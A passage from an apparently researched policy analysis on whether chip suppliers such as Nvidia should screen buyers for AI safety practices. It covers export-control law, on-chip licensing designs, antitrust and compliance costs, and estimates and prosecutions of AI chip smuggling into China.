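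Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want much tighter conditions because they believe that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

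On the earlier assumptions, the Malaysian company's 7,200 accelerators could pass the lower limit in 26 minutes and the upper one in under two days. The treaty would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept at a monitored site. Seven B200s have about that much, so a single NVL72 rack would have about ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and that it would mean giving up some useful AI. Their limits make sense only to someone who shares their estimate of the danger. For someone with a more moderate estimate, testing and security conditions are easier to defend than a ban.

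### Should the supplier judge its customers?

Nvidia would be a poor judge of most of these conditions. It releases its own AI models, so it would be assessing its competitors and seeing their secrets. It would also have to find that some of its best customers don't meet the conditions.

If a public authority certified buyers, relying on outside assessors, it would avoid this because Nvidia would only have to look up the certificate. The diffusion framework worked much this way, in that the data-centre company applied to BIS itself and answered for its own conduct. Under the January rule, the exporter applies, gathers the buyer's statements and certifies them. If a statement is false, officials have to work out whether Nvidia was careless or deceived.

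An assessor who depends on fees from the buyers it certifies may go easy on them. The framework accepted only assessors who had already certified a highly secure cloud provider for the federal government. That would ensure competence but not remove the financial pressure. To reduce that pressure, the authority could assign assessors itself and charge buyers a standard fee.

It is also unclear whom to certify, because the Malaysian company rents out accelerators and may never train a model. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a draft analysis of AI data-centre security that could help. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with most emphasis on operators.

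A certificate could divide the duties the same way. The Malaysian company would have to secure the building and the network, and admit large tenants only if they had their own certificates. The developer renting the chips would have to test its models. The draft covers only security, so somebody would still have to write the standard for testing.

### What the government can require today

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and take other action needed to carry out the act. BIS could issue the January rule without asking for public comment first. It could probably make a foreign buyer test whether its models can help with biological weapons, since national security is one of the act's purposes and BIS already restricts exports for such weapons. A condition about the reliability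 of a medical chatbot, for example, would be much harder to justify.

The act does not give BIS general control over domestic sales, such as a sale by Nvidia to a developer in Texas. This is a serious gap for a safety rule because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. A bill that the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026 would expressly extend the act to remote access, but only by foreign persons. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's authority in this area already broad and thinks the bill would mainly simplify licensing and enforcement.

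President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came closer to a domestic safety rule, though it only required reporting and did not make the supply of chips depend on good behaviour. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers report very large training runs, and it also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. The Malaysian company's 7,200 accelerators would have about a sixth of that capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks it showed that such reporting is administratively feasible, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

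Conditions on domestic sales would therefore probably need a new statute. An agency that based them on an older law could lose in court, as the FCC did over broadband. Congress would have to name the authority, set a threshold that exempts small buyers, and give refused buyers notice and appeal rights. The statute would also have to cover chips that a supplier keeps, such as the TPUs in Google's own data centres.

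### Who gets the chips, and who decides

Congress has so far spent more time on how to divide chips between American and Chinese buyers than on safety conditions for buyers. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have required suppliers to certify that American buyers had been given the chance to buy advanced chips first, before exporting them to China or another country of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill that October. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final law in December. A month later, BIS put a similar protection for American orders into the H200 rule.

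The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the defence bill, would give Congress a role in licensing chip exports. The version Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 would require the Commerce Department to notify lawmakers before licensing powerful chips for China and other adversaries. Lawmakers would then have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution, much as they can with arms exports. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop a sale the president wanted. The act would also temporarily ban sales of Blackwell-class chips.

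Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 B200s to sell, American companies want 90,000 and a Chinese company wants 10,000. Under the GAIN AI Act, the American orders would go first and the Chinese company could buy the rest if BIS granted a licence. Under the Overwatch Act's ban, the Chinese company would get nothing, even if the remaining chips went unsold. The first act is meant to prevent American shortages, and the second to prevent the sale itself. Neither makes a buyer's safety practices a condition of supply, so both would favour even a careless American developer.

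The White House has approached safety through voluntary promises. Nvidia and other companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

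Both steps concern Nvidia's own operations, and neither requires it to ask whether customers test their models. They might still be useful for conditional access later. The other five companies all develop AI models, so their auditors could produce some of the evidence that a public certificate would need. That depends on how demanding the January standards are and whether a public authority sees the results.

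### Licences inside the chip

A certificate is easy to revoke, but the chips keep running. Some engineers want to solve this by making the accelerator need permission to work. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that places thousands of small security blocks across the chip. A licence would work roughly as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
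2. The authority signs a licence for a fixed amount of computing, tied to that number so that nobody can use the licence twice.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key in its permanent memory.
4. The blocks count down the allowance as the chip works, and shut off essential circuits when it reaches zero.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The chip has room for them. The design's strength is that an attacker would have to disable many blocks, but every block is exposed on the chip's surface.

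Another design puts a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure between the accelerator and the outside world. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of blocks, but a successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. The processor would also have to inspect all data going in and out, and nobody has published how much that would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt Nvidia's existing performance counters. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined cheat and suggests using it only where data-centre operators cooperate, and using the enclosed processor for cases that need more assurance.

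None of this is ready. A review that Ansari cites found no working prototypes, and licences would affect only new chips.

An allowance also can't distinguish between uses of the chips. A licence that let the Malaysian company run its chips at 40% of full speed for 30 days would permit about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to train a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the company might need the same allowance to run chatbots for a hundred harmless tenants. Telling the two apart would require a chip that reports something about the work itself, which would be harder to build and more intrusive.

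The most serious objection is that a switch for stopping dangerous AI could also disrupt the hospitals, banks and armies that increasingly depend on accelerators. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who took the licensing service offline could shut down data centres across the world. Nvidia made a similar argument in August 2025, when it called kill switches a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in making this argument, but that does not reduce the risk.

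Better design could reduce the risk of accidents. If each chip renewed its 30-day licence ten days early, the service could be down for a week without stopping any chips. Chips could slow down instead of switching off when a licence expired, and the system could require signatures from several institutions so that one stolen key was not enough. But the first two measures would also help a cheat, who would get ten extra days of computing or keep the use of a slower chip.

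They do not prevent a government from misusing the switch on purpose. The United States published the diffusion framework, stopped enforcing it four months later and replaced parts of it with different rules, all within two years. A buyer may run an accelerator for longer than two years. If the licence were built into the chip, each policy change could apply to machines the buyer had already paid for, and a company in Malaysia would have to trust every American administration for as long as it wanted to use them.

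## What the duties cost competition

A duty on accelerator suppliers could protect the strongest of them from competition. Compliance costs would burden small rivals more than Nvidia. Nvidia could use safety as an excuse to favour buyers it has invested in, and it would learn its customers' plans from their answers to its questions. A government that relied on one company to enforce its rules might also become reluctant to act against it.

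### Compliance costs and firm size

Suppose a screening programme costs $50 million a year, however many chips the supplier sells. That adds $10 to the cost of each chip for a supplier that sells five million a year, and $1,000 for one that sells 50,000. If the smaller supplier charges $10,000 a chip and keeps $3,000 after production costs, the programme takes a third of that $3,000.

In practice, part of the cost would grow with the number of customers, which narrows the gap in cost per chip between large and small suppliers. If the programme cost $5 million plus $20,000 for each customer, a large supplier with 2,000 customers would pay $45 million, or $9 a chip. A small one with 50 customers would pay $6 million, or $120 a chip. That is about 13 times as much per chip, compared with 100 times if the whole cost were fixed. The harm to small rivals therefore depends on how much of the programme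 they have to build before their first sale.

Nvidia has not published what it spends on compliance. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that a global team evaluates potential sales, and that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Its board also has a new committee on national security and export controls. A start-up with 100 employees could not copy all this, and would struggle if officials came to treat it as the standard.

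Banks have long had similar duties under anti-money-laundering law. In 2020 GAO, the congressional watchdog, published what 11 American banks had spent on complying with that law. Direct costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to generalise from, but the difference suggests that small firms pay proportionally more, and that much of the cost grows with the size of the business.

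Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shows that a rule can also change whom customers buy from. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside technology firms they used, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer of these firms, and concentration among the firms rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

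In a second study, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Both studies rely heavily on comparing the market before and after the law, so other changes in 2018 may explain part of the results.

A cautious data-centre owner might similarly prefer the chip supplier with the best-known compliance department. Changing accelerators takes far longer than removing code from a website, so any effect on chip suppliers would probably arrive more slowly and last longer.

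### Small buyers

Checking also costs more per accelerator for small customers. A $10,000 investigation adds about $1.40 per accelerator to the Malaysian compute provider's order for 7,200, but $1,250 per accelerator to a university's order for eight.

Banks facing this kind of calculation have dropped customers. In 2018, GAO estimated from a survey that 80% of banks near the Mexican border limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk for money laundering, because these customers drew extra attention from regulators. Some of those customers were presumably laundering money, but the survey could not show how many.

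The network of correspondent banks, which many banks use to handle payments in foreign countries, shrank in a similar way. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of correspondent relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments grew, and that banks withdrew faster from countries with weak controls on illicit finance. Low profits probably contributed too.

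A small buyer that could not get its own accelerators would most likely rent them from a big cloud company. A duty on chip suppliers could therefore concentrate the cloud market as well as the chip market.

### Favouring companies Nvidia has invested in

Nvidia invests in some of the companies that buy its chips. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that it spent more than $70 billion on shares of partners and customers in its last fiscal year, including $40.6 billion on marketable securities and $17.5 billion on private ones. The private purchases, up from $1.5 billion the year before, are the clearer sign of investment in partners, because companies also buy marketable securities to store cash.

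SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, cites a *Financial Times* estimate from May 2026 that Nvidia had committed about $90 billion to investments and partnerships in 16 months. Nvidia has invested in two of its own customers, OpenAI and the compute provider CoreWeave. It has also announced partnerships with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms on independent financing platforms intended to mobilise over $500 billion.

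When chips are scarce, even a small stake in a customer can give Nvidia a reason to favor it. Suppose Nvidia owns 10% of a compute provider that wants the same 7,200 accelerators as the Malaysian company. Nvidia makes the same profit on the chips whichever company gets them, but if they would raise the provider's value by $100 million, Nvidia's stake would gain $10 million. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia could sell to both, and turning the Malaysian company away would cost Nvidia roughly $170 million.

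A safety duty would give Nvidia a respectable explanation for choosing its affiliate. American antitrust law already makes such choices hard to challenge. Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, describes the three-part test that a federal court used when the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook:

1. The monopolist and the rival had dealt with each other voluntarily, and presumably profitably.
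2. The monopolist still sells the product to similar customers.
3. By ending the relationship, the monopolist gave up short-term profit in order to harm competition.

The court interpreted the last part strictly, requiring that the desire to harm competition be the "only conceivable rationale" for the refusal. If the law required Nvidia to watch for dangerous buyers, caution would always be a conceivable rationale. The Malaysian company's claim would fail even earlier, because it has never bought anything from Nvidia.

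The evidence that Nvidia already favours some customers is mixed. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia acknowledged allocating chips to the customers it thought would use them soonest. That is a sensible way to ration scarce chips, since fewer sit idle, but it also favours companies that already have finished data centres.

Jim Keller of Tenstorrent, a competing chip company, said customers often felt pressured to buy Nvidia's networking equipment to be sure of getting its chips, though he did not think this was illegal (Daniel 2024, *Here's why Nvidia's aggressive sales tactics are in the DOJ's crosshairs*). Scott Bickley, an analyst, told Daniel that chip companies have always rationed their products and that Nvidia let its biggest customers use their own equipment. But those customers can design their own chips, so Nvidia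 has more reason to accommodate them than to accommodate a newcomer.

### The antitrust inquiries

Competition authorities in the United States and Europe are investigating much the same conduct. The US Justice Department began its inquiry in 2024. Officials were worried that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who also used other companies' chips. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that the department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia denied the report.

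The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia was still open in late October 2026, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The inquiry covers Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers. The department is also asking whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to hurt rivals. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face and promised to keep it open to everyone.

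Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designed its own accelerators, and hired Groq's founder and other senior executives instead of buying the company. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials are examining whether the aim was to avoid an antitrust review. It puts the deal at $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17 billion. Nvidia now produces an accelerator under the Groq name, so a buyer that Nvidia refuses may have one fewer independent supplier to try.

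The French inquiry goes back to at least September 2023, when investigators raided Nvidia's offices. The competition authority published a study of the AI industry in June 2024. A market study identifies risks and does not decide whether a company broke the law, though Kirkwood reads this one as a finding that Nvidia is probably abusing its dominance. In July 2026 the authority's chief investigator said the case was "nearing the end" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

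Less is public about the European Commission's inquiry. The Capitol Forum's *EU Nvidia Scrutiny Intensifies with New Questions on Data Center Components* (2026) cites two sources who said the Commission had asked companies how to define data-centre products and whether similar products used elsewhere were equivalent. Officials need to define a market before they can show that a company dominates it, so these questions suggest the case was at a fairly early stage in February.

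As of November 2025, Jackson and Hogg knew of no completed enforcement action on AI infrastructure anywhere. They recommend that authorities watch the growing network of shareholdings and supply agreements. If lawmakers gave Nvidia the power to refuse buyers now, they would be acting before three authorities had decided whether it misuses its existing power.

### What Nvidia would learn about its customers

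Good screening requires information that a customer would normally hide from a supplier. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that the users were "not my customers" and that knowing who they were was a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia could solve that problem by demanding those companies' customer lists, but it also sells cloud services and could use the lists to win the users for itself.

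Even dull technical answers can reveal a buyer's plans and bargaining position. If the Malaysian company's site had 24 megawatts of power and its order for 100 racks needed only 12, Nvidia could guess that the rest was for AMD's or Google's chips. If the company had already signed up tenants for March, Nvidia would know that the company could not wait for a better price.

Nobody appears to have documented Nvidia misusing answers to screening questions. The nearest evidence comes from a related market, cloud computing. Jackson and Hogg summarise a 2025 study by Federal Trade Commission staff, who found that partnerships with AI developers gave cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others could not get. Customers who expect misuse may also give vague answers, which would make the screening worse.

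### When a government depends on Nvidia

Kirkwood asks whether countries that go "all in" on AI will give up investigating a company whose products they need. A screening duty would give officials another reason to avoid a quarrel with Nvidia, because the government would rely on its records and employees to find smugglers.

The Justice Department is already asking for Nvidia's help in one set of cases while investigating how the company treats customers in another. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness that can help them charge smugglers, not as the focus of the smuggling investigations.

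The White House has also taken an unusual interest in who runs the company. Huang testified that President Trump called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive. He also said Vice President Vance offered to let administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, Mollman and Feldman report.

None of this proves that officials have shielded Nvidia. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, and that may be true. The antitrust inquiry began under President Biden and has continued under his successor. Members of Congress have been openly hostile. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott telling Huang that he did not care how "indispensable" Huang or others thought he was. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked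 why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk.

The White House's interest probably has more to do with Nvidia's importance to the economy than with its role in export controls. The hearing is therefore decent evidence that a government can grow attached to a dominant supplier, but it only weakly supports the claim that screening duties would cause that attachment.

### Is a narrow supply chain worth keeping?

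Some safety researchers think governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, which they would need if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. He has in mind a regime like the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed, under which countries would ban very large training runs and check that others do the same.

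He favors concentration because he thinks inspectors can track new chips far more easily if they all come from a handful of factories. He also argues that if chipmaking spreads to many countries, governments will find that difficult to reverse. Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he recommends acting early. He calls today's narrow supply chain "a governance asset" and would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it.

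Antimonopoly writers see the same concentration of suppliers as the problem. Slawson warns that the companies at the bottlenecks could pick the AI industry's winners by deciding who gets computing power, so that the best-connected models would survive instead of the best ones. SOMO doubts that Europe can be technologically independent if one American company controls the hardware under its AI models and cloud services. Narechania and Sitaraman's equal-service proposal comes from the same concern.

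The two sides disagree less about Nvidia than they seem to. Barnett's argument is mainly about factories and the machines inside them. If ten companies designed accelerators and TSMC made them all, inspectors would still need to watch only one company's factories, and buyers could choose among ten suppliers. The conflict over TSMC and ASML is harder to avoid, because new competitors to either company would mean new factories or new sources of equipment.

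Safety duties and competition also conflict over small buyers. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of accelerators to these buyers and encouraging them to use the cloud, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres. He argues that small buyers would still have broad access to computing power. But they would be renting it from companies that may compete with them and could change the terms.

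Whether to accept high prices and fewer choices for years depends partly on how likely governments are to need the power to stop AI development. Someone who thinks this is likely could reasonably accept them, but there is much less reason to if the main goal is to have developers test their models. Barnett thinks his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept less assurance, such as those that rely mostly on legal liability or companies' safety reports.

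Concentration could also undermine the restraint it is supposed to make possible, because a supply chain that is easy to monitor can still contain a company powerful enough to block limits. Barnett lists the growing political influence of AI companies, which can lobby against limits, among the ways governments could lose the option of restraint. The same concern applies to a dominant chip supplier, which would lose a great deal of money if governments capped training. Kirkwood notes that Huang complained to Trump about export controls and that the administration later relaxed them.

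### Five ways to limit the damage

Lawmakers could reduce these costs in several ways, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | How it helps competition | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on dominant suppliers only | Rivals avoid the cost | Refused buyers can turn to exempt sellers |
| Duties above a sales threshold | Start-ups avoid the cost | Exempt suppliers can fill large orders unchecked |
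| Published criteria | Pretexts are easier to spot | Diverters learn what to fake |
| Separate compliance body | Sales staff see less of customers' plans | Some of what the sales staff know |
| Public screening service | All suppliers pay the same per chip | Speed and some protection from politics |

Exempting everyone except Nvidia would leave too much computing power outside the duties. Other companies supplied about two fifths of new computing power, according to Epoch AI's 2024 estimates, and they would gain business each time Nvidia refused a sale. The exemption would also help companies that don't need it, since Google and Amazon could easily afford a $50 million programme. And if the duty depended on a legal finding of dominance, it might arrive very late, since the French authority has already been investigating Nvidia for three years.

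A sales threshold is better targeted, but a supplier faces the full cost of the duty as soon as it crosses the line. Suppose the duty begins at 50,000 chips a year and requires a $50 million programme. A supplier that earns $3,000 a chip would have to sell nearly 17,000 more chips to cover that cost, so it might choose to stay below the threshold. It could then fill six orders as large as the Malaysian company's every year without checking any buyers. Setting the threshold by order size would be safer. If every supplier had to check buyers of more than 500 accelerators, a start-up could still sell freely to universities.

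Published criteria would make favouritism easier to prove. If Nvidia approved 18 of 20 affiliated buyers with incomplete ownership records but only 8 of 20 unaffiliated buyers with the same problem, it would struggle to attribute the difference to chance. But the criteria can be biased. Nvidia could require buyers to install Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring and locating chips. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it, and a rule requiring it would disadvantage data centres that mix several companies' chips.

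A separate compliance body could be a walled-off department or an outside firm. China required something similar when Nvidia bought Mellanox, making Nvidia protect other companies' confidential information and keep its GPU and networking teams apart. For screening, sales staff could pass on their suspicions and get back only an approval, a refusal or a request for more documents. Nvidia's recent changes do not go this far. Huang has made the chief security officer report directly to him, which shows that he takes the role seriously but does not make the role independent of the person responsible for sales.

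A public screening service would help small rivals the most. If a government office ran the $50 million programme for both suppliers in the earlier example and charged a fee on each chip, both would pay about $9.90 a chip. Even if the office cost four times as much, the fee would be only about $40. Customers could give their plans to officials instead of Nvidia, and Nvidia could not use a safety check to favour companies it had invested in.

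Slawson's remedy also fits well with such a service. He wants new laws to enforce "compute neutrality", which would require suppliers of computing power to sell in whatever way earned that business the most profit, without trying to help their other businesses. A supplier following that rule would sell to a diverter who paid enough, so somebody else would have to decide which buyers to exclude.

The office would still need the suppliers' help, because a salesperson may notice a buyer dodging questions even when the buyer's paperwork looks fine. Suppliers should therefore keep a duty to report suspicious orders, which costs them much less than a full investigation. The office could become slow if Congress gave it too few staff, and foreign buyers might trust it even less than they trust Nvidia. Nor would it prevent political favouritism, since an administration could help a particular cloud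 company by approving its orders first. A refused buyer would then have to seek a remedy from a court rather than a competition authority.

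## How buyers get round duties on suppliers

A buyer turned away by a supplier may not appeal, because it may be able to get the chips, or the use of them, some other way. The case for gatekeeper duties assumes that getting round a refusal is difficult. Nearly all the evidence on how difficult it is comes from American export controls, whose targets in China have plenty of money and strong reasons to evade them.

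| Escape | What happens | Position under American export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion through an intermediary | A permitted buyer passes chips to a forbidden user | Illegal |
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | A restricted company buys through an affiliate in another country | Needs a licence if the parent is Chinese |
| Remote access | A user rents chips that it could not buy | Since November 2026, may need a licence above a set limit |
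| Switching suppliers | A user buys from a company outside the rule | Legal |
| Use of installed chips | An owner keeps running chips it bought before the rule | Usually legal |

A supplier's checks can, at least in principle, stop diversion and purchases by subsidiaries, but they do little about a user who rents chips, buys them from Huawei or already has enough.

### How much computing power smugglers move

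*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers modelled two routes, one using small shell companies and the other using cloud companies as fronts. They set a range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, and ran many simulations with values drawn at random from those ranges. Most of the ranges came from press reports. At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

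Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. About 480,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It listed the publicly alleged diversions and scaled them up to account for undetected ones, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of resellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The two methods are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence, because the reseller calculation draws on the CNAS model and both rely on some of the same newspaper investigations.

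The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. If investigators and journalists had found 130,000 H100-equivalents that actually reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%.

Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

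*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the total higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. At the power use assumed earlier for the Malaysian compute provider's racks, that is about 900,000 B200s, or two million H100-equivalents. If the chips were older models, which use more power for the same work, the H100-equivalent total would be little more than half that. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that countries record trade differently and that the customs category includes ordinary servers, but they infer from the average price of $350,000 to $450,000 that many are AI servers. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data, so outsiders cannot easily check the total.

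C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, counted only what it could document: 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $16.5 billion, roughly a thousand times the C4ADS total. C4ADS is almost certain that its count is too low, but the difference shows how much the larger estimates depend on extrapolation and a few very large cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions.

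### What American prosecutors have charged

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Supermicro with a scheme to divert servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to an intermediary that could not have stored or used them all, and that most then went on to China. The only specific figure they give for deliveries to China is $510 million of servers in April and May 2025.

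The table compares that case with three smaller ones. The chip counts for Supermicro and ALX Solutions are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Case | Made public | Quantity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Charges against two people |
| Janford Realtor | November 2025 | 400 A100s, an older model | Charges against four people |
| Hao Global | December 2025 | Over 7,000 H100s and H200s ordered, of which 1,776 are believed to have reached China | Guilty plea |
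| Supermicro | March 2026 | About 80,000 chips, mostly B200s or H200s | Charges against three people |

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) covered the Janford case when prosecutors announced it. In another case, Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive from New York, allegedly texted his business partner in 2024 that he wanted partners to help move Nvidia chips to China (Fortune, 2026). The Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over chips worth billions of dollars. Authorities in Asia have also brought cases, including one against a Chinese national over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

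*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in four of the federal cases. A supplier would struggle to detect these if it sold to a server maker several sales away from the smuggler.

The Hao Global case exposes a different weakness, because export screening is built around shipments that leave the country and the company's owner, Alan Hsu, could present himself as an American buyer. Hsu agreed to buy the chips from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million, according to The Wire China. Lenovo called this a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of smuggled chips. If they are right,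 a registry that covers only exported chips would miss the main smuggling route until after the chips had left the country.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, rents out accelerators in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres. It closely resembles the Malaysian company in the earlier example, but its orders were much larger. According to Bloomberg's analysis of customs data, by November 2025 it had imported hardware worth $4.6 billion containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. Its customers included the Chinese company Alibaba, and Thairath Online notes that American rules then allowed such rentals outside China.

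Accounts differ on how much of this Nvidia sold directly to Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware reports that the chips came through Aivres, an American subsidiary of the sanctioned Chinese server maker Inspur. Epoch AI names both Aivres and Nvidia as suppliers. Either way, Nvidia reviewed Megaspeed as a customer. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that the review had raised no red flags, even though Megaspeed had no revenue and unclear ownership.

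A company with no revenue, owners nobody could identify and plans to buy billions of dollars of controlled hardware should have prompted more questions. The lack of revenue alone proves little, since any new company starts without it, but unclear ownership and an outsized order are both among the warning signs described earlier.

The checks then went as follows:

- **2024:** The Commerce Department opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity. Late in the year, American officials inspected a Malaysian site and found Nvidia servers still in their boxes.
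- **Late 2024:** American authorities asked for records related to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).
- **May 2025:** BIS asked Nvidia for records of all its direct and indirect sales to the company.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the Department of Justice describes as its chief executive.

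Nvidia staff also visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres. They reported no evidence of diversion, but some equipment was still boxed and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them look inside. Teter halted shipments when he learned of this, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026).

The halt did not end Megaspeed's supply. Bloomberg found that the company imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware after the cut-off (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Some of that hardware may already have been in transit, or with server makers that had bought the chips earlier. Either way, a dominant supplier's refusal took effect slowly at best, because the supplier did not control all the stock its customers had already bought.

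The main allegation is that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips could have been in unopened boxes, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them went to China. Inspectors who drew seven serial numbers at random from the import records would have had a 95% chance of picking a missing chip, and could then have asked Megaspeed to produce it.

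Later reports strengthened the suspicion. The New York Times examined Chinese loan filings and found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, including 28 with Blackwell chips, at three companies linked to Alice Huang and her family. It identified the servers by matching serial numbers with records on the websites of the server makers Supermicro and Gigabyte (The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026)). Bloomberg separately found that two firms had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre tied to Huang and to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

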